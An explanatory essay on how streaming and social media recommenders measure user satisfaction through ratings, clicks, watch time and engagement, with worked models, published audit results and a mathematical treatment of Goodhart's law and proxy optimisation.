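In 2022 Netflix restored some of the detail it had removed from its ratings by adding a double thumbs-up, explaining that members' feelings could go beyond a simple like or dislike. Netflix's *How to rate TV shows and movies* lists the current answers as "Not for me", "I like this" and "Love this!". TechRadar's *Netflix just made it easier to rate movies and shows* reports that members can choose one on their phones at any point while they watch. This probably brings in more ratings, but some members give them before they finish watching.

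Netflix combines these answers with many other inputs, including which titles members start and whether they finish them, to improve its prediction of what they are "most likely to watch". Its recommendations also change when members watch a trailer or save a title to their list.

In a test that began in November 2026, Netflix comes closer to asking the three questions separately. *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026) reports the launch of AI Discover, a tab that suggests titles by theme. According to What's on Netflix's *Netflix Launches AI Discover*, the themes include "Something Light" and "Quick Watches", so a member can indicate what she wants tonight without rating anything. If she asks Netflix not to recommend a title, it prompts her to say whether she isn't interested or has already seen it. Only a limited number of members in the United States have the tab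 so far.

### The case for asking people

Ratings have advantages over viewing behaviour, even if Netflix now relies on them less. Viewers can use ratings to express dislike, whereas someone who sits through a film and regrets it may leave the same viewing record as someone who loved it. Viewers can also rate a film after watching it, but they press play before they know how good it will be.

Entering a rating also requires a deliberate judgement, whereas a person may play a film only because it appeared first on the screen. The noise in ratings is limited, since LaunchCast listeners who rated the same song in normal use and again in the survey mostly gave consistent ratings.

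A stronger claim is that ratings reflect considered preferences, the ones a person would endorse after thinking about them. The rental study gives this some indirect support. As customers gained experience, they shortened the extra delay before returning should films, but they did not rent fewer of them. They seem to have thought their plans were worth keeping and got better at carrying them out. If they had chosen documentaries only out of pretension, one would expect them to have learned to stop choosing them.

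That is evidence about plans, but a rating is a different kind of judgement. A viewer may give a documentary five stars because she thinks she ought to admire it, and be no happier for having watched it. Milkman and colleagues did not compare each customer's ratings with her rentals, so their study can't show whether her ratings would have matched the list she made in advance or the film she picked that evening.

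## Do clicks and viewing time measure satisfaction better?

A streaming service records what a viewer plays and when she stops, even if she never rates a film. Such records of engagement (clicks, plays, replies, viewing time) require no effort from her, and they show what she does rather than what she thinks she ought to admire. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences".

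Platforms also need something specific to predict. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a social media company's broad goal, keeping users entertained, doesn't help it decide which post to show to which user at a given moment. Clicks are useful for this because they happen within seconds and a model can predict them for any user and post. But people click before they know how good a video is, a problem YouTube ran into early.

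### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to increase the number of views. In a September 2012 blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and gave thumbnails that show cleavage as an example. It began instead to favour videos that people went on to watch, first in its suggestions and then in search, where it summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

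Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 100 times:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes watched per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid thumbnail | 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Plain thumbnail | 5 | 6 | 0.30 |

The lurid video gets four times as many clicks as the plain one but a third of the watch time. To rank videos by watch time, a program has to predict it before showing them.

In *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), YouTube's engineers describe using weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression predicts the probability *p* of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Its loss is −log *p* if the user clicks and −log(1 − *p*) if she doesn't. As *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains, the weighted version multiplies the loss by the time the user spent watching if she clicks, and leaves it unchanged if she doesn't.

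Take *N* showings that the model can't tell apart, of which *k* led to clicks and a total of *T* minutes of viewing. The loss over all of them is

$$-T\log p - (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{T}{N-k}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of a click according to the weighted model. The engineers want the average watch time per showing, *T*/*N*. Most showings don't lead to a click, so *N* − *k* is close to *N* and the odds are close to the average watch time. For the plain video, the odds are 30/95, or 0.316, and the true average is 0.30 minutes. The program can therefore rank videos by their odds.

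The odds equal the average watch time multiplied by 1/(1 − click rate), so they overstate it by 5% for the plain video and 25% for the lurid one. The method therefore still favours clickbait slightly, though this would only matter when two videos have nearly the same watch time. Minimising squared error on minutes watched would avoid this bias, because the prediction that minimises it is the average. But the few people who watch for hours would then dominate the loss, whereas the current method counts each minute once.

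Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports YouTube's claim that watch time kept growing by 50% a year after the change. Other factors could have caused much of that growth. Even if the new ranking caused all of it, the figure would show only that YouTube increased the watch time it was training for, not that people were more satisfied with what they watched.

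Viewing time is misleading whenever a video's value doesn't grow with its length. Someone with a dripping tap is better off with a two-minute video that shows her how to fix it than with a twelve-minute video that gives the same advice at the end. But measured by viewing time, watching all of the longer video counts six times as much as watching all of the shorter one.

YouTube has since come to a similar view. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that after a series of scandals YouTube had introduced two new internal measures of success within two years, and was still deciding how the new approach would work. More recently, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Beaupré, a YouTube director, said "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and that YouTube doesn't want to assume all viewing time is valuable.

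### The argument from retention

The best case for engagement comes from Netflix. In 2015, its only revenue came from monthly subscriptions, and members who no longer got their money's worth could easily cancel at any time. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt therefore argued that maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value that members got from the service. They expected better recommendations to persuade wavering members to stay and satisfied ones to praise Netflix to their friends, and estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than a billion dollars a year.

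Paying for another month of Netflix is a more considered decision than pressing play, but retention, the share of members who stay, hardly changes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that changing it by even 0.1 percentage points takes a very meaningful improvement. Viewing time changes more easily, and they had observed that improving it was strongly correlated with improving retention. Netflix therefore treated hours viewed as an early sign of retention, and retention as a sign of value.

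Netflix's repeated tests support this. Some A/B tests showed better retention without more viewing. When Netflix repeated these tests, the gain usually disappeared, whereas gains that came with more viewing were more dependable. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also give a reason not to simply ask customers what they want. Customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better.

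This is a good argument for a service funded by fees, but viewing can still rise without retention rising. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found several tests a year that clearly increased both, but a larger number that increased viewing without detectably changing retention. Some of those increases may have been valuable but too small to affect retention measurably, while others may have done nothing for members. The tests can't distinguish these cases, and the paper gives no figure for the correlation between viewing and retention.

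Hours are also a crude unit, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt admit. A film lasts 90 to 120 minutes, while a series may have 60 hour-long episodes. If a member finishes everything Netflix recommends, one such series earns as much credit as 30 to 40 films. They write that counting hours gives "far too much credit" to long series, and that counting distinct titles perhaps overcorrects in favour of films. Neither count distinguishes a series a member loves from one she leaves on in the background.

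For some other measures, Netflix couldn't tell whether an increase was good or bad. Members may start playing something sooner because the recommendations have improved. But more honest descriptions might lead them to take longer and choose better, because they skip titles they would have regretted.

Retention can miss large changes in how much members value a service. Suppose a member pays $15 a month for a service worth $40 to her. If the recommendations get worse and its value to her falls to $20, she still has no reason to cancel. Only members close to leaving affect the retention rate. Much of the turnover at Netflix also came from failed payments rather than decisions to leave.

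The argument is weaker still for services funded by advertising, as most social media platforms are. Their users pay no fee, so they don't decide each month whether the service is worth paying for. An hour that a user regrets can bring in as much advertising revenue as one she enjoys.

### A viewer in two minds

Advertising is only part of the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a company that wants only to make its users happy and looks at their behaviour to find out how. They compare it to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love the chips, or she may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

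Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's benefit. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, but the user gives up *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but she still gives up *W* for each one. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can stop it. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness.

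The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive self then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. This gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees all this. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the averages are:

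| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's moreishness (how strongly it tempts users to keep going) varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user's net benefit is zero. A company that kept making its content more moreish would see sessions grow longer until the user quit without warning.

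Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* is zero and the company raises *q* to 0.933 by offering content that stays interesting for longer, sessions again average 15 items, but the net benefit is 7.5. The company can't determine from session length alone which of these two situations it is in.

Moreish content may also be better. Suppose *v* rises by the same amount as *p*, starting from 1.5. The user's net benefit then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when *p* is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. If the company keeps raising *p* until sessions are as long as possible, engagement continues to rise, to 24 items per session, while the net benefit falls to zero.

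Retention would fall here, but only late, because each user keeps coming back until she gets nothing out of it. With many users it would fall more gradually, since those who benefit least would leave first.

Even this assumes, optimistically, that people know how weak-willed they will be. A user who expected to stop after ten items but always watched 20 might keep returning to a service that made her worse off, and retention would then fail as a measure too. The model also assumes that a user's reflective self is always right about what is good for her, which is debatable because people sometimes plan to spend an evening on something worthwhile and are glad they spent it on something silly instead.

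### A viewer who never sees what she would love

Engagement can be misleading even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the best option they are offered, on a platform that never offers some of them what they would like most.

On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items have the same basic value, *V*, for everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small share *p* of users (this *p* is unrelated to moreishness) and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. If one user in 100 is a fan, niche items are worth 99 to that user. Doing something else has a basic value of zero, and all these values vary randomly from visit to visit.

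Engagement is the chance that the user picks a recommended item. Utility is the value of whatever she does. If the platform recommends only popular items, then on each visit

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{2e^{V}}{1+2e^{V}} \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\left(1+2e^{V}\right)$$

When *V* is 1, the user picks a recommended item on 84.5% of visits and her average utility is 1.862. The average is higher than 1 because she picks the best of three options whose values vary.

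Besbes and colleagues add up visits over time by giving each visit δ times the weight of the one before. A discount factor δ of zero means the platform cares only about today. The weighting multiplies total engagement and total utility by 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.99 makes them 84.5 and 186.2.

They prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, no other policy achieves more engagement than recommending only popular items. They compare it with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, and goes back to two popular items once the user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. These are the changes with the mixed policy when *V* is 1:

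| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The experiment loses little because it is short. On the first visit, a user who isn't a fan picks a recommended item 75.5% of the time instead of 84.5%. She picks the niche item only 9% of the time, so for most users the platform stops recommending niche items after one visit. If the platform gives more weight to later visits, the loss on the first visit matters less.

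The 53.4% needs more caution because it averages enormous gains for a tiny minority with a loss of about 0.3% for everyone else. The table describes a limiting case in which fans become ever rarer and niche items become ever more valuable to them. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to her, while a popular item is worth 1. Averaged over all users, fans' gains add about 1 to the utility of each visit, however rare fans are. At a δ of 0.99, this accounts for 100 of the mixed policy's total of 285.7. The other 185.7 is what everyone else gets, slightly less than the 186.2 they had before.

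Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme assumptions. The platform doesn't know how valuable either type of item is, and the value of niche items varies smoothly between users. It offers one item of each type on each of a fixed number of visits, then offers only the type the user picked more often. When high niche values were rare enough and the platform gave enough weight to the future, this policy also traded a little engagement for much more utility.

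The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but it arises because a count of choices doesn't measure how much someone likes what she chose. If a fan already picks something on 84.5% of visits, that rate can rise only to 100%, even if her enjoyment rises a hundredfold. Viewing time might capture some of the difference, but a 90-minute film takes 90 minutes to watch however much she loves it.

The two models also call for different remedies. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user needs to see fewer of the items she can't resist, while in Besbes and colleagues' model, she needs to see items the platform has never shown her. A company that knows only how often people click can't tell which problem it has.

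### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how far engagement and stated preferences differ on a real service by auditing Twitter shortly before it became X. Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

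In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the page so that the user couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, users answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

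The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the tweets the algorithm chose and the latest tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
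| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24), and they lowered readers' opinion of that side (−0.17). People reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, after reading the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness but thought the other three emotions would decrease, since Twitter wants users to return. When GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers, the results were similar.

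The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to satisfaction. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, and they liked them less only when the tweets were political. The advantage was 0.06 standard deviations, which is small for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour, given that the alternative was just the latest tweets in chronological order. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, but the extra time was a poor guide to how much more they wanted the tweets it chose.

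Wanting to see more tweets like a particular one isn't quite the same as being glad to have read it. The participants also judged tweets one by one, and they might judge half an hour of scrolling differently. They were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% against 43%). The algorithm had probably helped people find some of the accounts they followed, so it had some influence on the latest tweets too.

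Milli and colleagues then tried an alternative feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. Compared with Twitter's own selection, these tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan, and they made people happier. But most of the improvement came from leaving out tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same.

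When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers also tried favouring those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But both rankings drew on only about 20 tweets, about half of which had already been selected based on engagement, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The researchers also only re-sorted tweets that people had already judged. Nobody used the new feed, so the results can't show that people would have been more satisfied with it.

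### A like and a reply are different signals

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of approval than others. People often share a post because they agree with it, but they may reply because it infuriates them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference using the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024.

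The researchers asked people how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, were to them. A language model then judged which values each post expressed. For each user, the researchers calculated the correlation between two rankings of the values, one by importance to the user and the other by how often the values appeared in posts or how strongly the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

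Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted when it selected from those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's own behaviour suggests why:

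| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies hardly correlated with their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies were only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply had a weight of 27 and each like or repost a weight of 1, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total, so the responses least related to people's values could count for more than the other two kinds combined.

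This explanation is plausible but untested. The study was observational, and its figures on people's own behaviour come from 961 actions by 149 people. It also measured whether posts matched people's values, which differs from satisfaction because someone may enjoy arguing with people whose values they don't share. Still, the study gives engineers a reason to check which behaviours they are counting before they decide whether engagement as a whole is good or bad.

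### Experiments that change what people see

Audits compare feeds at one moment, whereas experiments can follow people after their feeds change or after they stop using social media altogether. If people used social media only as much as was good for them, giving it up should make them less happy. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 and 2022 in which people who stopped using it didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This suggests that time on a platform can be a poor measure of its value. But these experiments removed the whole service, including friends' messages and the habit of checking a phone, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

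Experiments on ranking have had more mixed results. Milli and colleagues describe one by Guess and others (2023), which studied the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms over periods of two weeks to three months. It found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, so the lower opinion of opponents that Twitter users reported straight after reading a tweet may not last. But the experiment can't rule out effects that arise when a ranking changes what everyone posts. Polarisation is also a different outcome from satisfaction, and a feed could leave users dissatisfied without changing their politics.

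Piccardi and colleagues tested a milder change on Twitter by moving posts that were very hostile to political opponents further down people's feeds. People liked and shared posts as much as before. Participants in the Twitter audit often said they didn't want to see such posts. Milli and colleagues consider such evidence far from conclusive, but it suggests that a platform could show fewer unwanted posts without losing likes and shares.

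## When is the gap a case of Goodhart's law?

Ratings, clicks and viewing time all differ from satisfaction in some cases. Some of these gaps are examples of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes worse because people pursue it, but a measure can also be bad before anyone pursues it. People often attribute every gap to Goodhart's law, and an engineer who confuses the two problems will try the wrong remedy.

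In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that spending has risen and fallen with bank deposits, and restrict deposits to hold spending down. People may then move their money into something the central bank doesn't count, and spend as before. The old figures were accurate, but they were collected before the restriction gave people a reason to move their money.

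The better-known wording comes from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In her example, the more people expect students to get an upper second, the less that degree result shows about any one student. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and more absolute, since he wrote only that regularities *tend* to collapse.

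*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. This excludes many flaws that a metric has before anyone optimises it. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists four sources of trouble with metrics: unsuitable data, weak correlation with the goal, perverse incentives, and confusion about what the goal is. Self-reported diets in nutrition research, for example, are easy to collect but inaccurate, and this is not a Goodhart effect because they would be inaccurate even if nobody had ever used them to reward anyone.

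Suppose one label has a correlation of 0.1 with satisfaction, and another has a correlation of 0.7 that drops to 0.1 once a recommender is optimized for it. After launch, the two labels are equally poor proxies for satisfaction, but a survey before launch would have revealed only the first label's weakness.

### Where a recommender applies pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high values of the proxy. Training applies some, because the program searches for parameters that fit the labels. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) counts overfitting as an instance of the law, with the loss on training examples as the measure and the loss on new cases as the goal. Testing on held-out examples reveals overfitting.

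Choosing the item with the highest score adds optimization pressure. Picking one film from 17,770 applies much more of it than picking one from ten.

Engineers then choose among models. Suppose they test 100 equally good variants, and each test score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best score will beat the true figure by about 0.0025 on average, through luck alone. Netflix guarded against something similar in its contest by keeping the scores on half of the withheld ratings secret.

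Retraining adds pressure over time, because viewers and video makers can respond between one round and the next.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail under pressure. The examples here are invented, apart from the thumbnails.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The film at the top of the list is usually one that the model has overrated |
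| Extremal | The search reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | More viewing means a better evening, until the viewer falls asleep with autoplay on |
| Causal | The service's own action moves the proxy without moving the goal | Keen viewers rate many films, so the service nags everybody to rate, and gets more ratings but no more enjoyment |
| Adversarial | Other people act on the proxy for their own ends | Video makers use lurid thumbnails because the ranking counts clicks |

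An extremal failure can occur without an abrupt change such as falling asleep if the model assumes too simple a relationship. Suppose *h* hours of viewing give a viewer 4*h* − *h*²/2 points of satisfaction. One hour gives 3.5 points and two hours give 6. A straight line through those two points predicts 16 points for six hours, but the true figure is 6, the same as for two hours. An engineer who had records only of short evenings would have little reason to doubt the line.

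The causal variant often begins with a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to score long answers highly. Selecting answers by that score then produces answers that are long but not good.

### The best of 100 films

The regressional variant is the simplest, and we can work it out exactly. Each film has a true value *G*, and the model's score is *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program scores 100 films and picks the one with the highest score.

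The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.508, so the winning score averages 1.414 × 2.508 = 3.55. Value and noise have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of any score. The winning film's true value therefore averages 1.77.

| Films searched | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner | Average value of the best film |
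|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score is twice as high as it should be, but the chosen film is still better than one picked at random, which would be worth 0. Searching more films increases both the overestimate and the value of the chosen film. Regret also grows, from 0.45 with ten films to 1.13 with 10,000, because a larger catalogue contains better films that the program can fail to select.

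Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both are right, because an engineer who knows how noisy the scores are can halve them all to get the winner's correct expected value, but this leaves their order unchanged and recovers none of the lost value.

The correction does change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose film A has a score of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while film B has a score of 2.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate multiplies each score by the variance of the values divided by the sum of the value and noise variances. That gives 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so the program should recommend B.

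The correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all films but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. The rule that connects score and value is the same in both groups. The correlation is lower in the top 1% because those films have similar scores, so noise accounts for more of the differences between them. Anyone who stopped selecting because of the lower correlation would lose value without any benefit.

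### When choosing harder stops helping

Searching harder kept helping in the table because normally distributed errors are rarely huge. An error more than four standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 30,000 cases. The result changes if errors are occasionally enormous.

Suppose the films' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 99 in 100 scores match them exactly. A fault in the logs adds a random amount of up to a million points to each of the other scores, regardless of the film's true value.

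| Films searched | Chance of at least one faulty score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

The program usually finds a very good film when it chooses from ten, but when it chooses from 1,000 it almost always picks one with a faulty score, which is no better on average than a film drawn at random.

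Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. The fault in the logs has a maximum size, so its distribution only resembles a heavy-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the tail of the error distribution affects selection, mostly assuming that error and value are independent. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless, and strong if further selection does harm because, among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower values.

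| True value | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation among top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Value rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the average for no selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
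| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Higher scores go with lower values |

The reason is that, with power-law errors, a film that needs more luck to reach a threshold exceeds it by more on average when it does reach it. If the threshold is a score of 10, a film worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 and a worthless film needs at least 10. When the density of the errors falls as *x*^(−3.5), errors above a given level exceed it by two-thirds of that level on average. The film worth 1 therefore averages a score of 16 if it reaches the threshold, and the worthless film averages 16.7. With exponential errors, the expected overshoot is the same for both films, which is why the value levels off.

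A high correlation is little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and value. If ρ is 0.9, this share is about half, and if ρ is 0.99 it is 14%. With normal errors, by contrast, their formula for a ρ of 0.99 allows the program to select as few as one candidate in 50 billion before trouble starts. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with satisfaction and tolerate completely different amounts of pressure.

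Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for a system that accepts anything above a threshold score. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of value, the average value of the accepted items returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, as it is for normally distributed errors, and value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. They also tested two reward models, which rate text for training language models, and the scores looked light-tailed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

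Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice, and without it the outcome can be far worse than random. Suppose only the worst films have inflated scores, because their makers bought fake ratings. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 films would then pick one of the worst almost every time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which value falls without limit because the errors have thicker tails for worse items.

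*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the value. In one of its examples, the value averages 1 and the error tends to be large when the value is small. Among cases with an error above *x*, the average value is 1/*x*, so an error above 10 comes with an average value of 0.1. The paper also finds that when the two are linked this way, a lighter tail makes the value fall faster. Engineers therefore need to know which items get the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

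In recommenders, an error in a star rating can't exceed four stars, but plays and hours have no such limit. Steck and colleagues report that the popularity of videos roughly follows a power law, so heavy-tailed errors are plausible for play counts, though measuring those errors would also require asking viewers. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, and a service could similarly cap the credit given to one long series. A cap doesn't prevent every bad choice. In the 100-film example, one wrong prediction of five stars was enough to rank the worst film first.

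### Leaving out part of what matters

A proxy can also measure part of the goal perfectly and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality.

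With an invented starting point, and no quantity allowed below zero, the system might pass through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare capacity, and everything the designers care about either improves or stays the same. The middle row is the best state possible. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, but the proxy still climbs as steadily as before.

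Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem generalises this. Utility depends on several attributes, and the proxy on only some of them. Both are continuous and increase with every attribute they include. The possible states *s* are those where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and *C* is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower limit, and the system eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower limit. Otherwise the system could still lower an omitted attribute slightly, which would leave room under the constraint to raise a measured one.

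Their stronger result concerns how bad things get. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. If at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower limit, utility eventually falls to *u* or below. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every *u*, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.

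In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the lower limits were low, and they may not be. In the recommender example, the utility of a service that started with 3 of everything would rise from 12 to 14.1. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility function that is bounded below. This exclusion is strange, since there is surely a limit to how bad a viewer's evening can be.

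These objections weaken the claim of unlimited harm, but a more modest claim still holds. If the best possible state has any omitted attribute above its minimum, a system that fully optimizes the proxy can't end up in that state. Real recommenders stop well short of full optimization, and whether they do good or harm depends on where they stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or the designers could regularly revise the proxy to cover the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, no pair is better than another, and the guarantee of improvement no longer holds. The guarantee also requires that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designers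 review the proxy. But the model assumes that designers can observe the whole state at each review. In practice, they left well-being out because they couldn't measure it, so they might not notice when to step in.

### Predictions that change what they predict

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a model's score on fixed test data and its score after launch as

$$M_T(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[-\text{loss}(x, \omega)\right] \qquad G(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\omega)}\left[-\text{loss}(x, \omega)\right]$$

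where ω is the algorithm, *T* the fixed test data and *D*(ω) the data that arise once ω is in use. Researchers call this setting performative prediction.

A model in this setting can be perfectly accurate and still lead to bad choices. Suppose the homepage shows a film only if the model predicts that at least 10% of viewers will play it. When the homepage shows the film, 20% play it, and when it doesn't, 5% find it by searching. If the model initially predicts 12%, the homepage shows the film, 20% of viewers play it, and retraining raises the prediction to 20%. If the model initially predicts 8%, the homepage doesn't show the film, only 5% play it, and retraining lowers the prediction to 5%. Both predictions are now exactly right, but in the second case three-quarters of the film's potential audience never watch it. More data and further retraining won't help, because there is no error left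 to correct.

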